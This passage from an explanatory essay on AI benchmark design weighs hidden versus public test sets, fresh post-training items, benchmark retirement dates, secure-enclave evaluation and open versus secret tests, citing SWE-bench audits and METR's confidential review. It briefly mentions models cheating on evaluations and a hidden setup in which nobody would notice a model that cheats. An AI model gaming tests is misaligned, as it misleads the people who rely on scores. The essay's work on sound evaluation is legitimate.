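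Another arrangement pairs a public practice set with a hidden official one. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, does this in AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Developers can use the practice set to find and fix faults in their models, while the official score comes from questions they haven't seen. If a model gives acceptable answers to, say, 96% of the practice questions but only 84% of equally difficult hidden ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice set. Kaggle did the same in the photo competition, where 3,600 items determined the scores shown during the contest and another 8,400 determined the winners.

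Test items written after a model's training has ended can't be in its training data. But such items take a lot of work to write and check, so fresh sets tend to be small. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds its questions from recent scientific papers. In one part on computer science, Claude Opus 4 scored 52.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50.0%, each with a margin of 7.1 points, about what 50 questions would give, so the difference could easily be luck. A new set may also be easier than the last, so a higher score doesn't prove that models have improved. Testers can account for this by running some older models on the new set.

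Setting a retirement date for each test would make its loss of value predictable. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With a fixed end date, buyers would know when to stop relying on a score, and the test's sponsor would have to budget for a replacement. The date should depend on how fast scores rise, since a test of road-sign classifiers may stay useful for longer than a test of programming agents.

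Finally, an evaluator can test a private model on private items without either side revealing its material. One way is to use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The two sides agree on a test program, and they send the enclave the encrypted model and questions only after it proves cryptographically that it is running exactly that program. The enclave releases only the score. CAISI's project with OpenMined has a similar aim. But both sides have to trust the maker of the enclave's processor, and if nobody may read the model's answers, nobody will notice a faulty question or a model that cheats. It may be better to let a few people whom both sides trust read a sample of the answers.

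### Open tests and secret tests

The audits of the two coding tests strongly support making tests open. Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% still had serious faults. There is no reason to expect fewer faults in a secret test written with the same care, but outsiders couldn't find them. They also couldn't check whether the evaluator had a stake in the result. OpenAI audited tests on which its own models compete, so it matters that someone else could examine SWE-bench Pro and find many of the same faults. The 2019 workshop wanted open testbeds partly so that researchers could reproduce one another's results.

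The argument for keeping tests secret is that open ones lose their value quickly. Anyone could check SWE-bench Verified for errors, but any developer could also train on the same web pages. An error in a secret test may lower every model's score by a few points, while a leaked answer key can make the whole ranking meaningless.

Secrecy requires a lot of trust, even when the evaluator is careful. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

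A public testbed could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping the full test secret until it is retired, then publishing it. The testbed would release its methods, scoring code and some sample items at the start. To show that it hadn't changed the questions in between, it could also publish the SHA-256 digest of the sealed test file on the first day. Once the file was public, anyone could check that its digest matched. Outsiders could also look for faulty items and rerun the test on models whose weights are available. This wouldn't work for tests of hacking or biological weapons, whose questions may remain dangerous after retirement. For those, the government would have to let independent experts with security clearance inspect the items and publish their opinion.
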